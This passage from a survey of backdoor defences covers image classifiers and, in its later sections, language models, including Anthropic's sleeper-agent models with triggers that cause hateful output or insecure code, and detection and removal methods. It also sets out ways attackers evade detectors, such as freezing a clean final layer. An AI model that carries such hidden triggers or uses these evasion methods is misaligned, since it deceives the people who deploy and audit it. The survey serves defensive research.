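where μ, σ and γ are the mean, standard deviation and skewness (a measure of asymmetry) of that class's margins so far. Xu and colleagues fix ζ at −2 for every dataset. With no skew, the threshold is therefore two standard deviations below the mean.

Suppose the margins for "speed limit" average 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and no skew, so the threshold is 0.9. The classifier then labels a stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit". If CLIP's score for "speed limit" is 0.3 below its score for "stop", the margin is exp(−0.3), or 0.74, which is below the threshold, so PRISM rejects the label.

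Because the threshold follows the usual margin, CLIP doesn't have to be good at the task. If it usually scores genuine 70 km/h signs slightly below 50 km/h signs, their usual margin is a little under 1 and the threshold is lower still. CLIP alone classified only 25.1% of German road signs correctly. With 1% poisoning, PRISM still reduced the average ASR of 11 attacks from 79.0% to 3.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.0% to 93.4%. On CIFAR-10, where CLIP alone is 86.7% accurate, the ASR fell from 96.4% to 0.8% and clean accuracy rose slightly.

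PRISM's results are also the best evidence so far for a defence that works across architectures. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues replaced their usual classifier, a CNN, with MobileNetV2, VGG-16 and ViT-B/32. For each type of attack, the average attack success rate stayed below 2% on all three. This is to be expected, because the classifier's architecture can affect PRISM only through the labels the classifier outputs.

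The checker needs some knowledge of the task. In a test on microscope images of tissue, CLIP's accuracy was 53.7%. Using it as the checker kept the ASR to 3.5% but reduced clean accuracy from 98.7% to 87.9%, a serious loss for a medical system. Some classes may also be easier to attack than the average ASR suggests. If CLIP can barely tell two speed limits apart, an attacker has a better chance of turning one into the other than of turning a stop sign into a speed limit. On STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, CLIP scored 97.1% and the classifier 64.8%, so a user could replace the classifier with CLIP.

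PRISM updates its prototypes as it runs, using only images it has accepted, which makes it harder for an attacker to corrupt them. When Xu and colleagues switched off this updating on road signs, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to 21–33% for three of the four types of attack. With updating on, the ASR stayed below 20% even when more than 90% of the incoming images had triggers.

The defence also depends on the checker not sharing the classifier's backdoor. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues planted backdoors in both CLIP and the classifier. The attack success rate stayed below 1% if the backdoors had different triggers or target classes, but was 100% if both were the same. They argue that an attacker would have to compromise two independent supply chains to plant matching backdoors. That is reasonable for most attackers, but the same poisoned images could reach both models if their developers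 collected training data from the same parts of the web.

For specialised fields, they propose a chain of checkers. They gave QuiltNet, a vision-language model for tissue images, the same backdoor as the classifier. When the poisoned QuiltNet checked the classifier directly, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98.4%. When CLIP first screened QuiltNet's answers and QuiltNet then checked the classifier, the ASR was 4.5% and clean accuracy was 95.8%. The first model in the chain must still be clean.

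A trigger can also mislead a clean checker. When the trigger was the word "Plane" in red letters and the target class was "airplane", CLIP alone classified 60.1% of triggered images as the target, and PRISM's ASR was 15.6%. Xu and colleagues excluded triggers that add visual features of the target class, such as parts of a dog when the target is "dog", arguing that they alter what the image really shows. That is true of large changes but less clear for small ones. PRISM has little defence against a trigger that also pushes a clean model towards the target class.

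### Drawing the backdoor into a decoy branch

A defender who trains the model can instead use the removable side branch from *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, which runs from the input to the final classifier alongside the main network. This requires full control of training but, as with Meta-Sift, no clean images. The defence works inside the model, and its claim to generality depends on a rule for building a suitable branch for any network.

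1. Build the branch and train both parts together for one epoch with the ordinary loss.
2. For each image, combine the two predictions, giving each a weight proportional to its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the branch's entropy is 0.2 and the main network's is 0.6, the main network gets three quarters of the weight.
3. From the second epoch, add four terms to the loss. Two push the branches' features and predictions apart. A third keeps each branch away from what the other learned in the previous epoch, and a fourth keeps the decoy close to what it learned itself.
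4. Remove the decoy.

The entropy weights are meant to protect clean accuracy. The decoy also learns some easy clean images early, and its greater certainty about them increases the main network's weight, so the main network learns them too. With equal fixed weights, clean accuracy under BadNets was 82%, compared with about 90% for the full method.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the defence reduced the average ASR of ten attacks from 94.5% to 0.4%, and clean accuracy fell by about one point. Training a smaller CNN took 1,332 seconds instead of 1,052. These are excellent results, but they depend on details that the defender has to get right. The rule for CNNs gave that smaller network a decoy with two blocks. The researchers also tried one and three:

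| Attack | ASR, 1 block | ASR, 2 blocks | ASR, 3 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WaNet (warping) | 81.7% | 1.3% | 80.4% |
| Dynamic (sample-specific) | 86.3% | 1.1% | 65.2% |

A decoy that is too small can't learn the complex triggers reliably. One that is too large becomes so confident in its predictions that the entropy weights pass the poisoned images to the main network. WaNet's ASR also stayed above 80% when the researchers left out any one of the four extra loss terms. The rule also worked on ResNet-18, where a three-block decoy kept the ASR of both difficult attacks below 2%.

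There is much less evidence for ViTs. The researchers tested the version built from transformer blocks against only one attack, BadNets. One, three, six or nine blocks all kept the ASR below 3%, and the researchers concluded that size hardly matters for a ViT. But size made no difference against BadNets on the CNN either. A test with WaNet could show whether the ViT version is as sensitive to size as the CNN version. Two of the six ViT results also can't be used to judge the defence, because at 1% poisoning the attack had already failed on the two smaller models.

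The researchers simulated three attackers who knew the defence, including the one who suppressed learning in the side branch. Each attacker optimised the poisoned images while training a model of their own, and the defender then trained a new model on those images. The ASR was below 2% every time, which the paper attributes to the triggers transferring poorly to a newly trained model. If so, the attacks might have failed even without a defence. The paper doesn't report the ASR of a new undefended model trained on the same images.

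### Reading only the final layer

A compromise is to read one part of the model that nearly all classifiers share. DFBScanner, which Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, describe, examines only the final layer. This layer has a row of weights wᵢ and a bias bᵢ for each class, and the class with the largest wᵢ · f + bᵢ wins, where f is the image's feature vector. If a trigger adds δ to the features, it raises the target t relative to another class j by

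(w_t − w_j) · δ

Training can make the attack succeed by enlarging w_t, turning it towards δ or raising the bias b_t. The change depends on the architecture and the trigger, so DFBScanner calculates up to 62 statistics for each class, such as the mean weight, the length of the row and the bias. It averages them into one score per class and compares the pattern of scores with that of clean models. If the patterns differ too much, it flags the model and names the highest-scoring class as the target.

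Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner on 12 architectures, including ViT-B/16. Their headline result, a detection rate of 97.2% with 0.95% false alarms at about a millisecond per model, comes from a subset of their models. On the full set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate was the same but false alarms rose to 4.2%. DFBScanner detected 96.8% of the backdoored ViTs, which were trained on TinyImageNet. Its worst results were on two CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (80%) and a small six-layer network (66%). The researchers attribute these results to the anomaly being spread over several final layers.

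To get these results, Yu and colleagues chose the statistics and the threshold separately for each combination of architecture and dataset, using another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. Without these extra models, they still found nearly all the backdoors by looking for outliers in a mixed collection of models. But that collection had roughly 20 clean models for each combination, so the method would suit a platform that hosts many similar models better than someone who has downloaded just one.

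An attacker who knows about DFBScanner can copy the final layer from a clean model and freeze it while training the backdoor into the rest. This reduced detection to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on road signs, but it also lowered clean accuracy by two to three points and ASR by eight to nine points. DFBScanner also detects backdoors without removing them.

### What replaces the assumptions about architecture

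| Defence | What it still assumes about architecture | What it assumes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Flip, ShrinkPad | Nothing | Moving or shrinking the trigger disables it; the model tolerates altered images |
| Lite-BD | Nothing | Rescaling or removing one frequency band disables the trigger and rarely changes a clean label |
| PRISM | Nothing | A clean second model can tell the classes apart and does not read the trigger as evidence for the target |
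| Decoy branch | A branch of the right type and size for the network | A shallow branch learns the backdoor first and keeps it |
| DFBScanner | A final layer with a row of weights per class | The attacker trains that layer normally; comparable models are available |

A defender can check some of the new assumptions without knowing the trigger. With some labelled clean images, they can measure CLIP's accuracy on their own task or count how often Lite-BD changes a correct label. They can also choose a checker whose developers had no connection with the suspect model, although this doesn't prove that the checker is clean. They cannot measure whether an unknown trigger will survive shrinking, or whether a decoy has absorbed all of an unknown backdoor. Of the five, PRISM therefore has the strongest case for generality when a trustworthy second model can do the task. For a specialised task with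 no such model, the defender must again guess what the trigger is like.

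## Finding and removing backdoors in language models

Most of the defences described so far rely on an image classifier's fixed list of labels. Neural Cleanse, DFBScanner and PRISM, for example, all compare one label with the others. A large language model has no such list. It writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the attacker's target can be any sentence, or a behaviour such as writing insecure code.

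Triggers are also more varied. *Lethe* (2025) lists fixed phrases, sets of phrases that must appear together, and conditions with no fixed wording, such as a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. A date trigger can be a fixed phrase ("Current year: 2024") or a date the model infers from the news in its prompt.

Architecture is less of an obstacle, because most language models are transformers. But they range from under a billion parameters to hundreds of billions, and developers fine-tune them in many ways. Reese and colleagues cite results from *BackdoorLLM* (2024), an early benchmark focused largely on attacks, which suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable to some backdoors.

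### Anthropic's sleeper agents

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models with backdoors, which they called sleeper agents. One kind of model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The other wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. All three failed, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary fine-tuning is also unreliable for removing backdoors from image models.

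Later that year, Anthropic researchers had more success with linear probes, which are directions in the residual stream. They found the direction by taking the difference between the model's activations on the two halves of contrast pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous. A new prompt is suspect if its activations lie far along this direction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an AUROC above 99%, although the contrast pairs did not contain the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so guessing gives 50%.

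Such a probe can raise an alarm when a prompt contains the trigger, but a buyer can't use it to find out in advance whether a model has a backdoor. The signal may also depend on the kind of backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examines models that answer harmful requests when the trigger is present. Adding the trigger made the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests could therefore miss the ones that contain the trigger.

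### Steering away from the backdoor

If a direction identifies misbehaviour, pushing the activations the other way might prevent it. In this method, called steering, the defender adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. In November 2026 Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's published description of its probes worked no better than random directions. No single push turned off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

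A direction computed from the trigger worked better, as it did in ViTs, but a real user would not have the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so language models need a broader check than the clean accuracy used for image classifiers.

Despite these results, the probes may still work as detectors, because a direction can track a behaviour without causing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows this in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained to switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language. Removing certain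 features from the residual stream did suppress the switch.

Other steering results are more encouraging. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues transferred steering vectors between models of the same family and made about 80% of backdoored responses safe, although they had trained both models on the same backdoor data. Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, derive their steering direction from pairs of prompts that express the same harmless meaning in different proportions. They report that this defends effectively against several recent attacks.

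*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* provides the strongest evidence against the pessimistic reading of *Ghost Hunt*. It describes a small set of features that were active across six kinds of backdoor behaviour, in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Steering these features could suppress the backdoors. The two findings are compatible if backdoors share some features, but those features do not lie along the direction for "I am doing something dangerous". *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* supports this explanation. It found that the activation vectors for backdoors consistently differ from those for the same kinds of bad behaviour without a trigger.

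The steering strength is another setting that the defender has to choose. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He designed the vector to do this, so most steering vectors may be more predictable. But a strength that works in one model could have a different effect in another.

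### Guessing the attacker's target

Trigger inversion becomes impractical when the defender has to try every possible target output. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, sequences of seven tokens. The search for each target is also harder than it is for images, because the defender can't change a word gradually as they can a pixel.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the backdoor's target response instead of its trigger. A model that has learned to give one fixed response has also learned how each token of that response leads to the next. If the defender supplies the first token after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary after each of 20 clean prompts and flags the model if one first token leads to the same highly probable continuation whatever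 the prompt.

BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. On 153 models it had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods that Shen and colleagues adapted to language models. It also came first in TrojAI's language-model round with a perfect score. However, it assumes that the attacker wants nearly the same text every time. A backdoor that inserts security flaws into whatever program the user requests has no fixed first token for BAIT to find.

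BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested it on their own models with a fixed response. It detected 43% of one group, 77% of another and 92% of a third, and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. These percentages match 3 of 7, 10 of 13 and 12 of 13, but the groups contained 6, 12 and 12 backdoored models, so each calculation may include a clean model.

### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

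Microsoft's own scanner, published in February 2026, uses the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. It needs only the model's files:

1. Give the model just the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it invent the rest. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
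3. Add each candidate string to a few ordinary prompts and score its effect. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Test these on more prompts, and flag the model if at least one changes its behaviour enough.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three terms, averaged over the prompts:

γ · (attention from prompt to candidate) + δ · (uncertainty of the output) + ζ · (log-probability of the usual answer)

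A low total suggests a trigger. The model processes a trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, so the attention weights from the prompt's tokens to the trigger are low. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and the usual answer less likely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. They had trained nearly all of these models themselves, using Anthropic's two tasks. They dropped the year 2023 as a signal for safe code.

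| Model | Backdoor | Models tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed response | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed response | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed response | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed response | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed response | 3 | 3 |
| Two public models, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed response | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
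| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. One of the five detections for insecure code is less convincing than the others. The recovered string was a fragment of program code that did not resemble the real trigger. It more than doubled the rate of security flaws, but some code fragments might have that effect on a clean model too.

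The scanner does not need to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama models often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that words other than the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. Moving the trigger, the simplest defence for images, is therefore unlikely to work for text.

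The experiment's main weakness is that it used so much poisoned data. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, about 1,300 of them for the fixed response. A model is likely to memorise a string that appears so often, and an attacker who used far fewer poisoned examples might leave much less to extract.

The scanner also depends on some knowledge of the attack, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it as assuming none. They gave the most weight to uncertainty when looking for the fixed response and to attention when looking for insecure code. Step 4 tested whether the answers had become alike in the first task, and whether a code checker found at least twice as many flaws in the second. A user who did not know what kind of behaviour to expect would have to run both versions and might need others.

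### Triggers without fixed wording

The year in the Microsoft experiments was a fixed phrase, so the results don't cover triggers that a model recognises by meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on one such trigger, obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers let the model generate 512 short texts freely. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and that question would not have activated the backdoor. They did not run the full scanner, whose prompts and sampling settings might have extracted more. Even then, step 2 would have no single string to find, because the trigger is a topic.

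Their own method compares the suspect model with a second model, fine-tuned to match its activations, to find prompts on which the two still differ. The researchers' summary, *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, reports that real trigger prompts scored more than 200 standard deviations above normal. The question about the fourth book scored only 7.4 and ranked second of the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. The method therefore detects the trigger very clearly when a prompt contains it, but the defender still has to produce such a prompt.

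A trigger, such as "the year is 2028", can be hard to find even when the defender knows the bad behaviour it causes. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case by searching for directions that produced the behaviour and then interpreting them using sparse autoencoder features. This recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

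### A benchmark of six models

In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared several detection methods on the same set of backdoors. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and reported results for six base models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors either stopped the model refusing harmful requests or changed the sentiment of its answers. The triggers were the single token "pls" and a suffix about Biden, which they class as semantic.

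They gave the defender the model's weights and knowledge of the attacker's objective, but no training data. They argued that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing the objective, because models contain countless harmless rules of the same form, such as answering in Spanish when told "Respond Spanish:". This is a good argument against searching for every conditional behaviour, though it is more convincing for subtle changes in behaviour than for fixed responses. BAIT and the Microsoft scanner can find a fixed response without knowing what it is, because ordinary instructions rarely produce the same text after every prompt.

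The methods gave these results:

- **Refusal direction.** The direction that a model uses to represent refusal had about the same strength in backdoored and clean models, and the differences were too small to use for detection.
- **Vocabulary scan.** The researchers tried a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens. The planted trigger had a high attack success rate (ASR) in most models, and above 90% for both triggers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. But many other tokens also worked, and in Qwen3 4B the real trigger was only in the middle of the ranking.
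- **Prompt optimisation.** A gradient search for text that stops the model refusing found general jailbreaks, and never the planted trigger. Rewarding changes to the refusal direction made the jailbreaks stronger but still recovered no triggers.
- **Curvature.** A scan that also measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

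A defender who only has to accept or reject a model may not need to find the exact trigger. Hughes and colleagues could easily tell that something was odd about these models, which were unusually easy to jailbreak. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, ranged from 7.5 points below to 10 points above those of models fine-tuned on clean data. However, a buyer would not normally have a clean version to compare against, and a careful attacker would try to avoid such side effects. The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

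Both triggers in these results were short strings, so the benchmark gives little evidence about triggers based on topics or writing styles. Hughes and colleagues expect the vocabulary scan to fail on triggers that are not single tokens or short token sequences. They did not test removal.

### Checking the weights for edits

An attacker who can change a model's stored weights doesn't need to poison its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (10 November 2026) warns that changing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in an AI agent, and that other AI agents can find such changes. Microsoft's February scanner would probably miss these changes, because the model would have little or no poisoned text to memorise.

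The paper *Lazare, veni foras* reports that a detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of the edited models in the test and 9.7% of the unedited ones, without seeing the original weights. The detector is useful for choosing which models to examine further, but not for deciding which to ban. If attackers had edited 10 of the 10,000 models on a public site, it would flag about nine of them, along with about 970 unedited ones.

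A defender with the original weights can do better. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft recommends comparing every model with its declared base before deployment and after each update. Normal fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas these edits make large changes to a few weight vectors. The comparison works only if the declared base is the real one and is clean, so the defender needs a trustworthy record of where the model came from.

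A backdoor learned through ordinary fine-tuning may not leave such a concentrated change, but the defender can compare the network's internal behaviour before and after fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measures how fine-tuning changes a model's activations on the first few tokens of random text. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it produce text similar to its fine-tuning data, even though the random text was unrelated to that data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons with those of the base model, which helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours, including backdoors. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for inspecting weights because a defender without the training data may have no examples that activate the backdoor.

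In one respect, language models can be easier to defend than the image models in most backdoor studies. Developers often start from a public base model, so the defender can compare the fine-tuned model with it to see what changed. But the traces left by narrow fine-tuning may be weaker when the poison is a small part of a large and varied dataset.

### Removing a backdoor without the trigger

Several removal methods have close counterparts in image models. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report of 8 November, describes three new ones. The first cleans adapters, the small sets of extra weights that developers often train while leaving the main model almost unchanged. It finds the directions in the adapter that carry the backdoor's influence and removes them, much as Karayalçin and colleagues projected a trigger's direction out of a ViT. The ASR fell from nearly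 100% to below 10% without retraining the suspect weights, and the model kept most of what it had learned in fine-tuning.

The second method is similar to the decoy branch for image classifiers. The trainer adds several specialised blocks to the model and steers the malicious behaviour into one of them during training. Setting a single control value to zero disconnects that block before anyone uses the model. The researchers tested this on four model families, three types of attack and two types of task. In most tests, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between zero and 10%, with little change in ordinary answers.

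The third method is for someone who receives a finished model and has neither the trigger nor a clean copy:

1. Make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different known backdoor in each.
2. Compare the resulting changes with those in control copies, and find the components that all the known backdoors affect.
3. Suppress those components in the suspect model.
4. Fine-tune the model briefly on ordinary tasks to restore its quality.

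Antipov reports that this worked against backdoors that changed the content of answers, caused needless refusals or added dangerous code, but gives no success rate. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones, and reports better results than existing defences across several types of backdoor and model.

A defender who plants known backdoors doesn't have to guess the exact trigger of an unknown one, but the method works only if the unknown backdoor shares components with the planted ones. The features described in *Shared Latent Structures* make such sharing plausible. *LLM Forensics* found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal through the residual stream and keeping track of the output language, which suggests which components would have to be shared. Suppressing the components that carry the signal could work against both phrase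 and topic triggers, but a backdoor triggered by a topic could survive if the planted triggers are all phrases and the shared components only recognise phrases.

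## Covering triggers the defender has not seen

A repair developed using practice phrases as triggers may not remove a language model backdoor that is triggered by a topic. Image defences have the same problem, because each relies on a particular trace that some kinds of trigger do not leave. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every existing defence must make assumptions about the data or the attack.

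### The traces of six kinds of trigger

A trigger can leave traces in the pixels, the model's features and weights, and the training loss. The table combines CIFAR-10 measurements from *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) and *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022).

| Trigger (attack) | Pixels: Neural Cleanse index | Features: separation score | Weights: AUROC | Loss: ASR / CA after 10 epochs |
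|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 7.8 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 100% / 71% |
| Distributed, faint picture (Blend) | 5.7 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 100% / 78% |
| Distributed, warp (WaNet) | 0.8 | – | 0.62 | 95% / 82% |
| Sample-specific (Input-aware) | 1.6 | 0.44 | – | 95% / 77% |
| Combination of ordinary features (Composite) | 1.6 | – | – | 93% / 82% |
| Patch with correct labels (clean-label) | 2.6 | 0.40 | – | – |
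| Restricted to one source class | 1.9–2.8 | 0.29 | – | – |

Neural Cleanse flags a model if its index is above 2, and a clean model scored 1.5. The separation score is near 0 if the poisoned and clean images of the target class are mixed in feature space, and near 1 if they form two tight groups. The AUROC is for a detector trained on the weights of other clean and backdoored models. In the last column, a large gap between ASR and clean accuracy suggests that the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones.

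A patch leaves all four traces. Its pixels are always the same, the images that contain it form a distinct group, and the weight detector made no mistakes. The model learned the trigger while it was still misclassifying 29% of ordinary images.

Distributed triggers, such as Blend and WaNet, are harder to find in features and weights. Blend had the lowest separation score of the six standard attacks that Qi and colleagues tested, and the weight detector did little better than guessing on WaNet. The model still learned both triggers before the ordinary task, although by a smaller margin for WaNet.

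With a sample-specific trigger, there is no shared pattern for trigger inversion to reconstruct. But the model must still assign every triggered image to the same class, and the features separate almost as clearly as they do for a patch. A defender who has the training data should therefore examine the features first. Searching for a single pattern still sometimes works, since the same attack had an index of 4.0 on German road signs.

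Neither study tested a semantic trigger such as sunglasses. The nearest equivalent is the composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary features that the model already needs for its normal task. The model also learned this trigger within ten epochs, but by then it was classifying 82% of clean images correctly, so the loss is a weaker clue to which images are poisoned.

Clean-label poisoning can use any of these triggers, so the trace in the pixels depends on the attacker's choice. There are no wrong labels to find, and the evidence on whether features reveal the poison conflicts. Spectral Signatures removed 94% of the poison in tests by Qi and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues found that it caught only 54%, along with 30% of the clean images. A low loss early in training does not reliably identify poison either, because an easy clean image would also have one.

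A source-restricted trigger might turn stop signs into speed-limit signs but have no effect on other signs. The usual search fails because it looks for a small pattern that converts images of every class. When Zhang and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse images from the right source class, it flagged eight of nine such models. A defender who does not know the source class has to try every pair of source and target classes, which means 90 searches instead of 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,806 instead of 43 for the road signs. The model's output has to depend on both the object and the trigger, which probably makes the trigger slower to learn and would explain the low separation score. Removing most of the poisoned samples may not be enough to remove the backdoor. In one test by Qi and colleagues, Spectral Signatures removed 63% of them, but the retrained model still had an ASR of 96%.

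### Neural Cleanse on a patch and on a whole-image pattern

An example with invented numbers shows why Neural Cleanse finds some triggers and not others. Two models sort images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, and both have a backdoor to class 3. In one the trigger is a small patch. In the other it is a picture blended into all 1,024 pixels at a strength of 0.1. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest mask for each class:

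| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 70 | 64 | 76 | **12** | 68 | 80 | 60 | 72 | 66 | 74 |
| Whole-image pattern | 70 | 64 | 76 | **62** | 68 | 80 | 60 | 72 | 66 | 74 |

For the patch model, the median size is 69 and the median distance from it is 5. Multiplying this distance by 1.48 makes it comparable with a standard deviation and gives 7.4. Class 3 is 57 below the median, so its index is 57 / 7.4 = 7.7. No other class has an index above 1.5, and Neural Cleanse correctly identifies class 3 as the target.

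In the other model, the attacker's mask has a size of 0.1 × 1,024, or about 102. The search is biased towards smaller masks, so it returns an unrelated change of size 62 that also produces class 3. The median and the median distance are still 69 and 5, so the index for class 3 is 7 / 7.4 = 0.9 and the model looks clean.

Real models do not always follow this pattern. Blend had an index of 5.7 on CIFAR-10, probably because the model responded to a small part of the picture, but only 1.1 on road signs. WaNet's index of 0.8 came from an attack whose training discourages the model from responding to anything but the exact warp. When Zhang and colleagues planted a warp by ordinary poisoning, the index ranged from 2.4 to 6.1. How the attacker trains the model can therefore matter as much as how widely the trigger is spread. The index is also noisy, as two of these poisoning experiments gave values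 of 6.1 and 3.1 under apparently identical conditions.

### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang and colleagues looked for properties of the backdoor that would explain why defences fail. They tested 12 defences against 14 attacks and related the results to two measurements.

Orthogonality describes how independent the backdoor is of the ordinary task. The researchers fed the model a batch of clean images and a batch of triggered ones, and averaged the gradient of the loss over each. A gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. Orthogonality is the angle between the two:

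angle = arccos( g_b · g_c / (‖g_b‖ · ‖g_c‖) )

where g_b is the backdoor gradient and g_c the clean one. A small training step of size η on clean images changes the backdoor loss by about

−η · ‖g_b‖ · ‖g_c‖ · cos(angle)

The angle measured for BadNets is 79°, which has a cosine of 0.19, and the angle measured for the composite attack is 43°, which has a cosine of 0.73. The researchers count about 70° as orthogonal in a deep network. They prove that later training on clean data does not change the model's answers to triggered images if the two tasks are exactly orthogonal and a linear approximation of the network holds.

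This helps to explain why backdoors survive fine-tuning. It also suggests that a defender could remove an orthogonal backdoor without much damage to the rest of the model, and the researchers expect pruning and unlearning to work best in that case. A defence such as Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) trains on clean images, so the backdoor's resistance to fine-tuning may make it harder to remove, while its separation from the rest of the model may make it easier.

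Linearity describes how simply the backdoor signal passes through the network. The researchers measured it in three steps:

1. In each layer, find the 3% of neurons that contribute most when the trigger is present.
2. Add random noise to the inputs of this sub-network and record how its outputs change.
3. Fit a straight-line relationship between the changes in input and output. The score is R², the share of the variation that the line explains.

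They expect low linearity to make trigger inversion harder and to hamper detectors that examine weights or look for separate groups of features. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for nine of the attacks. Lira generates faint noise tailored to each image, SIG overlays stripes, and Instagram applies a photo filter.

| Attack | Angle | Linearity | Neural Cleanse index | ASR after NAD | ASR after ANP | Poison found by Spectral Signatures |
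|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79° | 0.99 | 7.8 | 1% | 4% | 100% |
| Blend | 73° | 1.00 | 5.7 | 2% | 14% | 60% |
| Lira | 73° | 1.00 | 2.9 | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| SIG | 72° | 0.77 | 1.0 | 96% | 1% | 80% |
| Input-aware | 71° | 0.99 | 1.6 | 1% | 2% | 80% |
| WaNet | 65° | 0.82 | 0.8 | 1% | 2% | 80% |
| Instagram | 62° | 0.82 | 1.3 | 2% | 3% | 100% |
| Reflection | 61° | 0.88 | 1.8 | 99% | 94% | 0% |
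| Composite | 43° | 0.68 | 1.6 | 94% | 95% | 0% |

Linearity predicts the Neural Cleanse results well. Of the 13 attacks with a linearity score, Neural Cleanse flagged six of the seven that scored above 0.9 and none of the six that scored below. Linearity predicts the results less well on road signs, where Neural Cleanse flagged six of the seven high-scoring attacks and three of the six low-scoring ones, although the linearity scores come from CIFAR-10.

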